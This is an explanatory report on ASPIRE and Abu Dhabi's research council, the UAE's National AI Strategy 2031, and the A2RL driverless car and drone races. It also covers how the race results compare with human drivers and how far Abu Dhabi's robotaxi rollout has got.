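# ASPIRE and the UAE's plan to lead in AI and autonomous systems

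## ASPIRE, the national AI strategy and who is in charge

ASPIRE is a government body in Abu Dhabi that runs technology competitions and manages research programmes. Its best-known competition is the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), in which driverless cars and drones race. ASPIRE is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which sets research priorities for Abu Dhabi, the capital and largest of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

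In its National AI Strategy 2031, the UAE's federal government set the goal of making the country a world leader in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2031. A federal minister of state, Omar Al Olama, has held the AI portfolio since 2017. The emirate of Abu Dhabi also wants to become a world centre for autonomous systems, meaning vehicles and robots that sense, decide and act without a human operating them. It is home to MBZUAI, a university devoted to AI; G42, a company that builds AI systems and data centres; and MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI. ASPIRE formally answers to the government of Abu Dhabi, while the strategy belongs to the federal government, so the connection between them is not obvious. From abroad, though, all of this can look like a single national programme that uses the races to promote itself.

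### ASPIRE and its parent council

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then ruler of Abu Dhabi, created ATRC in May 2020 through Law No. 14 of that year, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020). The law replaced a 2019 law on an Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority, so ATRC was the emirate's second central research body in two years. The 2020 law defines advanced technology research broadly, including AI, robotics, aerospace, food, construction and energy. ATRC proposes research policy to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council (in effect the emirate's cabinet), sets priorities, supervises government-funded programmes, approves grants and can found companies. Its first secretary-general was Faisal Al Bannai, who at the time ran the state defence group EDGE, according to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). He still holds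 the post.

ATRC has three arms, none of which is named in the law. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) does applied research in its own centres, on subjects from AI and robotics to cryptography and propulsion. VentureOne, a later addition, takes prototypes to market. ASPIRE identifies problems for others to solve and funds their attempts.

ATRC announced ASPIRE in November 2020 as its "technology programme management pillar", in a press release carried by the business news site Zawya. According to the release, ASPIRE's work would be mostly administrative. Its staff would consult industry, write problem statements that research could answer, choose research partners, allocate money, set milestones and check progress. ASPIRE was also already designing several competitions. It was to run the Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge (MBZIRC), with a prize fund of US$5 million,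 and was preparing a contest with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American organisation that runs prize competitions.

The emphasis has since shifted from programme management to competitions. *ASPIRE*, a web page by the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) about its subsidiary, keeps the programme management label and adds "business development", but every example on the page is a competition: the XPRIZE contest on hunger, a maritime edition of MBZIRC, and A2RL. On its own website, ASPIRE has dropped the label and calls itself ATRC's "innovation acceleration arm", mentioning grand challenges and competitions in the same sentence.

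This is more a change of emphasis than of function, because ASPIRE was set up to do more than hold races. On another page, ASPIRE says its staff review current and planned research across Abu Dhabi's government bodies, look for gaps and duplicated projects, and make recommendations to the emirate's leadership. They also design and administer competitive research grants. In January 2022 ASPIRE announced about US$54 million for three "virtual" research institutes.

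### How a grand challenge works

A grand challenge is a public competition with a prize for performing a hard technical task. The sponsor first writes a problem statement, describing a task that nobody can yet do reliably in terms clear enough for a judge to tell whether a team has done it. The sponsor then sets the deadline and the rules for entry, equipment and scoring. Teams build their systems, often largely at their own expense, and the sponsor pays the ones that succeed.

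With a research grant, by contrast, the funder picks a proposal and pays in advance, and the money is spent whether or not the idea works. A prize funder does not have to guess which approach will win, and a contest may attract people who would never have applied for a grant. The drawback is that teams solve the task as written, so if it poorly represents the problem the sponsor cares about, even an excellent winning entry may be of little use.

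The best-known model is a series of contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2004 it offered US$1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could most quickly complete a desert course of about 140 miles. Nobody won, and the best vehicle got less than eight miles. DARPA repeated the contest in 2005 with a US$2 million prize, and five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, with Stanford University's entry first. A third contest, in 2007, took place on mock city streets with other traffic. Several engineers from those teams went on to lead the first commercial self-driving projects, and this precedent makes a driverless race look like a sensible use of government money. But DARPA set tasks close to the use it had in mind, which was military vehicles that could cross rough country without a driver.

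### What the strategy contains

The federal government announced the AI strategy in October 2017, according to the OECD's database entry *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025). It presented the main elements at a summit in Dubai in February 2018. The Cabinet launched the finished plan in 2019, at a meeting covered in Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy*. The full text is the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. It seems to date from late 2018, since its authors treat the February 2019 summit as still to come. They organised it around eight objectives:

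1. Build a reputation as a destination for AI.
2. Make priority sectors more competitive by deploying AI in them.
3. Develop an "ecosystem" of AI companies, with funding and an accelerator.
4. Adopt AI across government and customer services.
5. Attract and train people for jobs that AI makes possible.
6. Bring leading research capability to work with industry.
7. Provide the data and infrastructure needed to be a test bed for AI.
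8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

The five priority sectors are resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity. The government expected the list to change as the economy matured. Much of the detail is tentative. The strategy presents many initiatives as things the government "will" or "could" do, and gives examples from Singapore, Estonia or Australia in place of a worked-out design. A UAE official submitted the strategy's OECD entry in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. The entry lists the strategy as active and records that nobody has evaluated it.

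In his foreword to the strategy, Al Olama links the 2031 vision to up to AED 335 billion (about US$91 billion) in extra growth. The strategy team calculated this figure using the national accounts and a review of what AI could already do in each industry. It represents a 26% rise in output if automation happened "to the full extent it can in each industry".

That makes the figure an upper limit. It assumes that every firm in every industry adopts everything that is technically possible, and it doesn't subtract the cost of adoption. The calculation also has no date, so it doesn't imply that the gain will arrive by 2031. The paper compares the figure with an estimate by the consultancy PwC, which expected AI to add AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030. It describes the similarity between the two totals as "almost a coincidence", because PwC projected growth over time while the government's figure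 measures a one-off potential. Relative to the economy it refers to, the government's figure is nearly twice as large as PwC's. Its AED 335 billion is a 26% gain, which implies a base of about AED 1,290 billion, whereas PwC's sum is 13.6% of GDP, which implies an economy of roughly AED 2,600 billion in 2030.

Logistics, the category closest to ASPIRE's vehicles, accounts for AED 19 billion (about US$5 billion) of the AED 335 billion total, or just under 6%. Resources and utilities account for AED 91 billion, and services and trade for AED 136 billion. The logistics figure includes AI's potential contribution to airports, ports and freight as well as road vehicles, so only an unknown part of it could come from driverless transport. Officials who cite the total in support of autonomous vehicles are using a figure that mostly covers other sectors.

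### Does ASPIRE carry out the strategy?

The strategy does not mention ASPIRE because officials wrote it before ASPIRE existed, but two of its promises come close to describing what ASPIRE does.

Under objective 4 the government undertook to launch "National AI Challenges", which resemble ASPIRE's competitions more in name than in description. The model was Australia's National Missions Program, a public investment scheme that began with health. The challenges were to address the UAE's own problems, which the strategy listed as high rates of obesity and heart disease, many road deaths, poor air quality, and poor results in education. People in government, universities and companies would propose ideas, and the best would receive funding, mentoring and access to data. ASPIRE's competitions recruit teams from all over the world and pay for a demonstrated result, and ATRC presents their subjects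 as world problems. ATRC's and ASPIRE's own descriptions of the contests do not mention mentoring or access to government data, which made up much of what the strategy offered.

Road safety is the only real overlap between A2RL and the strategy. The Advanced Technology Research Council lists A2RL under "safe mobility for the future", and the strategy's list of national problems included unsafe roads. The connection holds only if racing software makes ordinary roads safer, which is a large assumption.

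The second promise is in objective 2, where the government committed to funding "demonstrator projects" in logistics and transport. The strategy was meant to exploit the country's airports and the port of Jebel Ali, and its intended uses were air traffic management, baggage handling and aircraft boarding. A driverless race is a demonstration of a kind, but it is not one of those uses.

The strategy does not mention driverless vehicles. Its examples of AI on the roads are traffic sensors, timetables that adjust to incidents, and facial recognition that monitors drivers for fatigue.

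ASPIRE's races best match objective 1 of the strategy, reputation. The government planned to begin with activities that would present the UAE to the world as a test bed for AI, and to build a brand on them. ATRC gave almost the same reason for ASPIRE's competitions in its 2020 release on Zawya, which said they would strengthen Abu Dhabi and the UAE as an international research hub. In this sense the races serve the strategy, as publicity with technical content. But the government warned that this objective "relies heavily on achieving the other seven", so by the government's own terms, publicity without the research, the data and the companies would not meet it.

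ATRC's founding law, ASPIRE's launch announcement and the two bodies' descriptions of ASPIRE's work do not mention the AI strategy. The launch announcement comes closest, with a sentence about aligning ASPIRE's priorities with the "broader development goals" of Abu Dhabi and the UAE, but that is too vague to establish a formal link. If ASPIRE had been set up to deliver the federal strategy, at least one of these documents would probably mention it, though some other official text may make the connection explicitly.

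### The minister and the Federal Authority

Al Olama was the world's first minister responsible for AI, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. He took on responsibility for the digital economy and remote work in July 2020. In 2023 he also became director general of the federal prime minister's office and the Dubai crown prince's office.

The minister's original powers over AI were modest. In the strategy, his office brokers partnerships, supports other ministries and trains officials. Oversight of the strategy went to a separate council with members from every emirate and from both levels of government. This suits a federation whose emirates keep a good deal of power, but it also meant the minister had to persuade people whom a minister in a unitary state might have been able to instruct.

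In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, created the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data and put Al Olama at its head. It reports directly to the Cabinet. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) says the Authority absorbed Al Olama's own AI office, the digital government side of the telecoms regulator, and the federal data office. According to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the Authority will develop and lead the national AI strategy, propose laws and policies, manage government data, set standards, and oversee digital services.

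The wording of the announcement suggests that the Authority's powers do not extend to ASPIRE. The Authority is to ensure "compliance across federal entities", and ASPIRE is not a federal entity. For the emirates, the requirement is weaker: the Authority is to ensure "alignment and integration" between federal and local digital projects. A minister with that mandate can call a meeting about A2RL, but the announcement does not give him the power to cancel the race, change its rules or redirect its budget. The decree-law behind the announcement may define alignment more precisely, but it would be surprising if the announcement had left out a federal power to direct an emirate's research council.

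ATRC's founding law also places it under the Abu Dhabi Government, through the emirate's Executive Council, and gives no federal minister a role. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints ATRC's board and secretary-general. The Executive Council approves ATRC's strategy, budget and structure, receives a report from it every three months, and can change its functions or attach it to another body.

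Abu Dhabi also has its own AI policy body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. It develops and carries out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs the council. Its vice-chairman, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also the first chairman of ATRC's board. Zawya's *New council to develop and implement AI policies in Abu Dhabi* lists Al Bannai among the founding members. This council and the Executive Council have far more authority over ASPIRE than the federal minister does.

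ASPIRE and the federal AI strategy are less separate in practice than in law. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he created the emirate's AI council as its ruler. He can align ASPIRE's work with the federal strategy if he wants to, but this would happen through high-level politics that outsiders have little chance of observing.

### "No brakes": the statements of October 2026

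The limits of Al Olama's office affect how to read his most quoted recent remarks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development on safety grounds, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. On 8 October the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, in *عمر العلماء* (2026), reported Al Olama's response in a CNBC interview. He said the UAE would not press the brakes on AI or ask companies to stop, and he called its position cautious optimism. He acknowledged risks but thought people were greatly overestimating what AI systems can do, and he ruled out the bleakest scenarios.

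In the interview, Al Olama objected to AI firms calling themselves "labs", because the word makes them sound like non-profits working for the public good when they are businesses seeking revenue. He said governments should focus on holding these companies accountable, and that the argument over whether the technology is dangerous misses the point. He added that the UAE already has regulation of this kind, designed to act in advance without restricting innovation.

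Al Bannai, whose council oversees ASPIRE, had been blunter two days earlier. At the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi, he dismissed talk of slowing down as "bla, bla" and said everyone was going ahead at full steam, according to *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju* (2026), a report from the Serbian daily Danas. The source is thin, but the position matches the minister's, so the federal and Abu Dhabi sides seem to agree, at least on the pace of AI.

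Al Olama sounded less relaxed two years earlier, when he warned that governments must set boundaries for AI or risk losing control of it (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). Six days after the "brakes" interview appeared, he urged the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). These statements are compatible if one separates limits on how AI is used, which he wants, from limits on how fast companies develop it, which he rejects. He does not address Amodei's worry that development itself could be the hazard, in which case rules on use would come too late.

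Accountability also needs somebody to enforce it, and the UAE's record on enforcement is weaker than the interview implies. The country has had a federal data protection law since 2021, but as of June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations that would make it workable or clearly designated a supervisor for private companies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Businesses expect Al Olama's new Authority to finish the regulations and start enforcing them.

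## What the races and other competitions have shown

Between April 2024 and September 2026, ASPIRE staged three multi-car races and two drone championships under the A2RL name. Competitors in each event use identical machines but write their own software, so differences in results come mostly from the software. The machines have become much faster, but they still fail often enough to determine who wins.

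### The cars and the rules

The car is a Dallara SF23, a single-seater from Japan's Super Formula series, with computers and sensors where the driver would sit. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), members of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) team that won in 2024, describe that year's version in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*. The car has a 550-horsepower engine, three lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses), four radars, seven cameras and a precise satellite positioning receiver. A 16-core processor and a high-end graphics card run the software. The organisers supply the cars, and each team writes the code that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking.

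Nobody on the team may help the car during an official session. Race control can send it flags, such as a speed limit or a ban on overtaking, which the software must obey. In 2025 the engineers could not touch a keyboard, TUM's Markus Lienkamp said in Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025). In 2024 each session began on cold tyres, so the software had to work out how much grip the car had as the tyres warmed up.

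Much of the driving is planned before the race. TUM made a three-dimensional map of the circuit because satellite signals fail on parts of it, and then calculated the fastest line. The team also divided the track into small cells and gave each one a grip multiplier, θ. If a general model of the car allows an acceleration *a* at a given speed, the software limits the car to θ × *a* in that cell. The engineers raised θ corner by corner as testing showed what the car could manage.

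During the race the software generates many possible paths covering the next four seconds. It discards any that would leave the track or go too far beyond the car's limits, then scores the rest on speed, distance from the ideal line and risk of collision. It predicts where rivals will be mostly by treating each as following its own fast line, adjusted for its current position and speed. This works well until another car slows down unexpectedly. In all three events, a car has crashed into one that had done so.

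### Three races

| | April 2024 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Yas Marina, full layout | Yas Marina, North layout | Imola, Italy |
| Prize money | US$2.25 million | US$2.25 million | None reported |
| Teams in the competition | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Cars in the final | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Cars that finished | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winner | TUM | TUM | Kinetiz |

The 2024 event had a time trial, two-car "attack and defend" duels, and a four-car final. In one duel, TUM's car hit its opponent. TUM's software had predicted that the other car would continue towards the inside of the corner and had planned to follow it, but the other car braked early.

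The final was slow and messy. Smithsonian Magazine reported spins, a stranded car, a crash into a wall and a running time of about an hour for eight laps, though other accounts give six or seven laps. By its own account, Unimore, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia's team, led until the last lap. It finished third behind TUM and Constructor, a German university team. The fastest lap in the final took 2 minutes 19.2 seconds, and the best lap by a car running alone that week took 1 minute 57.9 seconds, so the presence of other cars slowed laps by at least 18%.

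By November 2025 that penalty had largely disappeared. TUM's best lap in the six-car final was 58.1 seconds, according to *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, an account by the university's robotics institute, TUM MIRMI. This was quicker than the autonomous record of 58.87 seconds that Unimore had set in qualifying three weeks earlier. The cars could also overtake. Unimore passed TUM for the lead on the second of 20 laps.

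Unimore lost that lead when the two leaders came up behind Constructor's car, which was in last place. The institute says the car had slowed to a crawl, while Autosport's sponsored article *A2RL Season 2 Finals show a lot can happen in a short time* says it had stopped in mid-corner. Unimore's car clipped it and slid off, while TUM's passed on the inside and went on to win. TII Racing came second and PoliMOVE, from the Politecnico di Milano, third, according to RACER's *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola* (2026). TII Racing is the team of the Technology Innovation Institute, ATRC's research arm. Its second place is good evidence of local ability, but its entry also means that ASPIRE runs a contest in which a sister organisation competes.

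### How close the cars are to a human driver

ASPIRE has mainly measured its cars against Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver who helps to develop the league's cars. At the November 2025 event, he and TUM's car ran ten laps together. Kvyat's best lap was 57.57 seconds and the car's was 59.15, according to the technology site tbreak, so the car was 1.58 seconds, or 2.7%, slower. A2RL compares this with a gap of about 10 seconds in 2024, and NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026) repeats the comparison.

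Comparing the gaps in seconds exaggerates the improvement because the layouts were different. In 2024 the cars drove the full 5.28-kilometre circuit, and the best took nearly two minutes. In 2025 they drove the shorter North layout in under a minute. The same difference in skill produces a smaller gap in seconds on a shorter lap, so percentages give a fairer comparison.

The percentages for 2024 don't quite agree. Politecnico di Milano put PoliMOVE's lap of 1 minute 57.854 seconds, the best of the event, 12% behind Kvyat's. Hoffmann and colleagues put TUM within 10% of him, though TUM's lap was a second slower than PoliMOVE's. A 10-second gap on PoliMOVE's lap would be about 9%. If the true figure was between 9% and 12%, the cars cut their percentage deficit by a factor of 3 to 4.5. Measured in seconds, the deficit shrank by a factor of more than six.

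Even the lower figure is a large gain for 18 months' work, though it may not all be due to software. The Race's *Everything we learned from A2RL's 2025 Abu Dhabi return* describes the 2025 car, the EAV-25, as an upgraded version of its predecessor. The two layouts also have different mixes of corners, and the software probably handles some corners better than others.

Claims that an autonomous car has beaten a human depend on which human lap it is compared with. Awan (2025), in *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification*, reported that Unimore's lap of 58.87 seconds beat a professional driver's benchmark of 59.20. But the driver had set that benchmark while collecting data, and Kvyat beat it by 1.63 seconds a few weeks later. The exhibition probably makes the software look slower than it is, though, because TUM's lap of 58.1 seconds in the final that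 evening was within 1% of Kvyat's best. A2RL said that the fastest autonomous lap in testing at Imola came within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark by Juju Noda, a Super Formula driver, which is also a gap of about 1%, assuming a lap near the pole time.

The claim that TUM's lap would have been good enough for Formula 1 is weaker. Lienkamp told Khaleej Times that Formula 1 lets a driver qualify at up to 7% off the fastest time, and that his car was well inside that margin. The car was within 7% of Kvyat's time in A2RL's demonstration, but the Formula 1 rule compares drivers in Formula 1 cars, so Kvyat's time can't be used in place of a Formula 1 pole lap.

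The exhibition's finishing order does not show which car was faster. TUM's car started ten seconds ahead and crossed the line first, by less than a second according to Autosport, which called the result a huge leap. If Kvyat had gained 1.58 seconds on every lap, he would have caught it during the seventh of the ten laps and finished almost six seconds in front. GPblog reported that he stayed behind because the plan did not include an overtake. A2RL (2025) said the aim was to compare fastest laps and "not who crossed the line first".

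GPblog also reports that the autonomous car crashed during its warm-up for an earlier attempt at the comparison, at Suzuka in Japan in November 2024, a failure that best-lap figures don't include.

### Imola: the fastest cars did not finish

The race at Imola on 5 September 2026 was A2RL's first outside Abu Dhabi. The five teams tested for nine days, sometimes in rain and hail, on a narrow, hilly circuit with little room for error. Unimore qualified fastest with a lap of 1 minute 37.314 seconds, followed by PoliMOVE, TUM and Kinetiz. Kinetiz was 2.936 seconds, or 3%, slower than Unimore, a bigger gap than the one between Kvyat and TUM's car the year before.

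Aletihad's *UAE's Kinetiz wins A2RL's first international autonomous car race in Italy* (2026) reports that TUM's car developed a technical problem on the formation lap, the slow lap before the start, and returned to the pits. Unimore led from the start, with PoliMOVE less than a second behind. Then a technical failure stopped Unimore's car abruptly and PoliMOVE's hit it from behind, putting both out of the race. Kinetiz took the lead and won the 12-lap race almost 11 seconds ahead of Constructor.

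Only two cars finished the A2RL race at Imola (Martins, 2026, *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros*), and they were the two slowest qualifiers. The three fastest dropped out, two through technical faults and one because it was following closely when the car ahead failed. The official results still listed PoliMOVE third, Unimore fourth and TUM fifth.

It is hard to say how far PoliMOVE's software was at fault. At the race's top speed of 252 km/h, a car one second behind another is about 70 metres back, and it would need about 120 metres to stop at the braking rate TUM recorded in 2024. A human driver might well have hit Unimore's car too, although the cars may have been going more slowly when they collided.

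The published accounts do not identify Unimore's fault, which could have been mechanical or a safety response. TUM's software has three levels of emergency stop, and in the most severe the car applies all its brakes and points its wheels straight ahead. If Unimore's car did something similar, it worked as its engineers intended, but a stop that protects a car on an empty track can cause a crash in traffic.

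Eight of the 15 cars in the three finals finished: two of four in 2024, four of six in 2025 and two of five at Imola. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and Imola was a new and harder circuit, but finishing rates show no improvement to match that in lap times. Mustafa Alp, whose company wrote software for the winner, Kinetiz, accurately said the team had shown a "stable baseline" and that the next target was "becoming the fastest as well".

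Kinetiz is a joint entry by Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, the UAE technology company K2, and Alp Autonomy, a software firm that joined in 2025 and worked on most parts of the driving system. Aletihad and other UAE media called it a UAE team, and ATRC's Faisal Al Bannai described the win as a significant achievement for the country. NTU called it a Singapore team in a headline.

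Much of the research seems to come from Singapore. *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes racing software developed by NTU and K2. Ten of the 11 researchers work at NTU and one at K2. They collected data from real cars at up to 256 km/h, but used simulation to test how the software handled rivals, where it succeeded in 88.3% of encounters.

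### The drone races

The drone contests are a stricter test of perception because the aircraft carry few sensors. In April 2025 A2RL and the Drone Champions League held a US$1 million event in an Abu Dhabi exhibition hall. Each drone had to fly two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, using one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The organisers banned outside positioning systems, and the drones did all their computing on board.

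*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that won the main time trial, from MAVLab at Delft University of Technology. One neural network picks out the gates in the camera image, and the software combines this with a model of the drone's motion to estimate where the drone is. A second, very small network sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained this second network in simulation by trial and error, varying the properties of the simulated drone so that the network would cope with a real one that behaved differently.

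MAVLab also won a knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three world champions in a row. Its drone finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59, but recorded no time in the final. None of its opponents recorded a time in these three races, so the drone never beat a human who completed the course in the same heat. It was clearly faster, though, as the best human time in the semi-finals and the runner-up race was 19.14 seconds.

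The team trained several versions of the control network and found that, here too, the faster ones were less robust. The most reliable version took about 23 seconds to fly the course and completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. The team attributes most of the failures to development or hardware problems. MAVLab came only third in the race with four drones flying at once, because its software had no way to avoid collisions. TII Racing won that race, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*.

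A second championship followed in January 2026, with US$600,000 in prizes. TII Racing's drone flew the fastest lap, in 12.032 seconds, and MAVLab's best was 12.832, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. MAVLab won the main multi-drone race, a format for which it had not been equipped nine months earlier.

This time the human, world champion MinChan Kim of South Korea, beat TII Racing's drone by five races to four in a best-of-nine final. Kim was already ahead in the deciding race when the drone hit a gate and could not recover, so a failure decided the contest, as at Imola. Nine races give a better comparison than a single knockout heat, and they suggest that the two were about equal on that course.

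### Shared data and ASPIRE's other competitions

The races have also produced data that other researchers can use. Klemp, Ebner and colleagues (2026) released recordings from the 2024 event in *A2RL Vmax*, with contributions from all eight teams. The dataset has about 305,000 lidar scans, and professional annotators marked the position of every visible race car in 28,791 of them. It covers 297 scenes, including the four-car final.

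Vmax is mainly valuable for detecting objects at long range. Public datasets from ordinary roads mostly support detection up to about 80 metres, whereas almost half the labelled cars in Vmax are further away. At 200 metres a car may return as few as ten laser points, which makes it hard to detect. Detection at this range also matters for motorway driving.

In the racing dataset, the annotators labeled only race cars, and all the recordings come from one circuit. The researchers left three teams' recordings out of the standard version because ordinary road cars were visible behind the race car. That was sensible for a racing dataset, but it also shows how different the recordings are from street traffic.

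ASPIRE's other large competitions set very different tasks. The maritime edition of MBZIRC offered more than US$3 million to teams whose drones and crewless boats could find a target ship and remove objects from it without satellite positioning. The final took place off Abu Dhabi in early 2024. The task was closer to a practical use, coastal security, than anything in A2RL. XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, a US$15 million contest run by the XPRIZE Foundation with ASPIRE's backing, has no bearing on Abu Dhabi's ambitions in autonomous systems. Teams had to develop substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet that matched the originals in taste, texture and nutrition.

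### What a closed track cannot test

Klemp and colleagues make a reasonable case for racing as research. Autonomous vehicles tend to have accidents in rare situations, and high-speed emergencies are too uncommon on public roads to study easily, but they happen every few laps in a race. Racing also penalises excessive caution, which developers can otherwise use to hide weak software.

A race includes only some kinds of emergency. Every moving object is a car of the same model, going the same way round a track that the teams have already mapped. The software doesn't need to recognise a child or a cyclist, or to give way at a junction. The rules also set which car has priority when one tries to pass another, so the software rarely has to guess what another car will do.

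Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026) at Oxford Brookes University raise a similar objection about racing itself. In *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, they examine whether autonomous cars could compete directly with human drivers. They accept that the cars have come close to human lap times, but point out that this was under controlled conditions, with staggered starts, speed caps and wide safety margins. Close racing against people would require the software to infer opponents' intentions and weigh risks, which current systems do poorly. This weakness is likely to be a bigger problem among ordinary road users than among professionals on a closed circuit.

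Racing also rewards a different attitude to risk. A team can repair a wrecked car, and a season with one win and one wreck is a good one. An operator carrying passengers has to keep serious crashes extremely rare, and proving that they are rare takes an enormous amount of driving. Each car that finished at Imola covered about 60 kilometres in the race. Human drivers typically go many thousands of times further between serious crashes, so even if all five cars had finished, the race would have provided almost no evidence of how often they would cause a serious crash.

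## Driverless vehicles in public use, and what the races contribute

Since November 2025, people in Abu Dhabi have been able to hail driverless taxis. The driving technology comes from two Chinese companies, WeRide and Baidu, and WeRide was running trials in the emirate about three years before the first A2RL race. The closest link between the races and working vehicles is SteerAI, a company started by ATRC. SteerAI supplies equipment for the race cars and has agreed to automate robots for the UAE's land forces.

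### The plan and its targets

According to Middle East AI News, no single authority coordinated the departments dealing with autonomous vehicles before July 2024. That month Sheikh Khaled, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, created the Smart and Autonomous Systems Council (SASC) (Sharjah 24, *Khaled bin Mohamed establishes “Smart Systems Council”*, 2024). Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs the council. Its members include the heads of the emirate's police, transport and economic departments, the federal industry minister, and ATRC's Faisal Al Bannai.

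SASC's job is to write a strategy for autonomous systems, plan the infrastructure and suggest incentives for investors. It can propose regulations, but the founding notice from the Abu Dhabi Media Office does not give it the power to issue them. Other bodies do the practical work under its supervision. In July 2026, for example, the emirate's transport authority, Abu Dhabi Mobility, introduced the first licence plates for trial and commercial driverless vehicles, Aletihad reported. SASC also has "strategic oversight" of A2RL, according to the organisers' press release on the Imola race, carried by City AM (2026). Having one council supervise both the races and the taxis should make it easier to pass lessons between them.

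Abu Dhabi's main transport target is for autonomous vehicles to make 25% of all trips in the emirate by 2040. Abu Dhabi Mobility repeated the target in a March 2025 announcement on Zawya. Aletihad later described the same target as 25% of trips by "smart transport", a term that could include more than driverless vehicles.

The economic target belongs to the Smart and Autonomous Vehicle Industries (SAVI) cluster at Masdar City, a group of companies that design, build and test such vehicles for land, sea and air. SASC reviewed the cluster at its first meeting, on 25 July 2024 (*Hamdan bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs first meeting*, Aletihad, 2024). The Abu Dhabi Media Office reports a projection that the cluster will add AED 90–120 billion (about US$25–33 billion) to GDP, but gives no target year or jobs figure and doesn't specify whether the sum is annual or cumulative. The range is roughly five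 to six times what the national AI strategy expected from AI in the whole logistics sector. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because SAVI includes manufacturing, but the gap is a reason to treat the larger one cautiously.

### Robotaxis

WeRide began trials in Abu Dhabi in 2021 and a commercial service in December 2024. Passengers can book its cars through Uber, and a local company, Tawasul Transport, helps operate them. In autumn 2025 WeRide received a permit to run the cars without a safety operator on board, and driverless rides began on Yas Island that November, according to WeRide.

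In February 2026 Abu Dhabi Mobility extended the robotaxi service to Khalifa City, Masdar City and Rabdan (Aletihad, *Abu Dhabi Mobility expands operation of Robotaxi*, 2026). The service already covered Yas, Saadiyat, Reem and Maryah islands and the airport, according to Virgin Radio Dubai. It is unclear how many of these areas have cars running without a safety operator.

The second operator, AutoGo, is a subsidiary of the UAE technology company K2 and uses Baidu's Apollo Go driving system. The partners opened fully driverless rides to the public on Yas Island in January 2026, according to TechNode (2026). In March they expanded on the island and offered free rides, with three other islands to follow, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi expands operations for autonomous taxis on Yas Island* (2026).

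WeRide reports its fleet for the Middle East as a whole, including Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh. It had about 150 vehicles there in November 2025. WeRide's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), put the fleet at about 400 at the end of July 2026 and about 600 three months later. That is fast growth, but in 2025 WeRide had planned to reach 1,000 by 2026. It had also planned to cover most of central Abu Dhabi by the end of 2025, and now aims for full coverage by the end of 2026. Baidu and AutoGo said they aimed to deploy "hundreds" of vehicles in 2026.

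Passengers have used the service much less than the fleet figures might suggest. Abu Dhabi Mobility counted 31,075 trips in the first half of 2026, or about 172 a day, according to *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Vehicle Trips Surpass 31,000 In H1 2026*, an article on the trade site PlantAndEquipment.com. WeRide's robotaxis in China averaged 21 trips a day each in the third quarter, and at that rate about eight cars could have made all of Abu Dhabi's trips. Either most of the emirate's robotaxis spend little time carrying people, or the official count leaves out some trips.

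The service is also very far from the 2040 target. If each of the emirate's roughly four million residents made just one trip a day, robotaxis would account for about one trip in 23,000. Robotaxi trips rose by nearly 150% in 2025, but from a small base. Abu Dhabi Mobility's total up to March 2025 was only about 30,000 trips.

Distance driven is an even less reliable measure of public use. Dubai's robotaxis had driven more than four million kilometres by August 2026 but made only 7,613 passenger trips, according to TAG 91.1's *Dubai advances autonomous mobility as robotaxi travel tops 4 million km*. That is over 500 kilometres per trip, so nearly all the driving must have been testing or travel without passengers.

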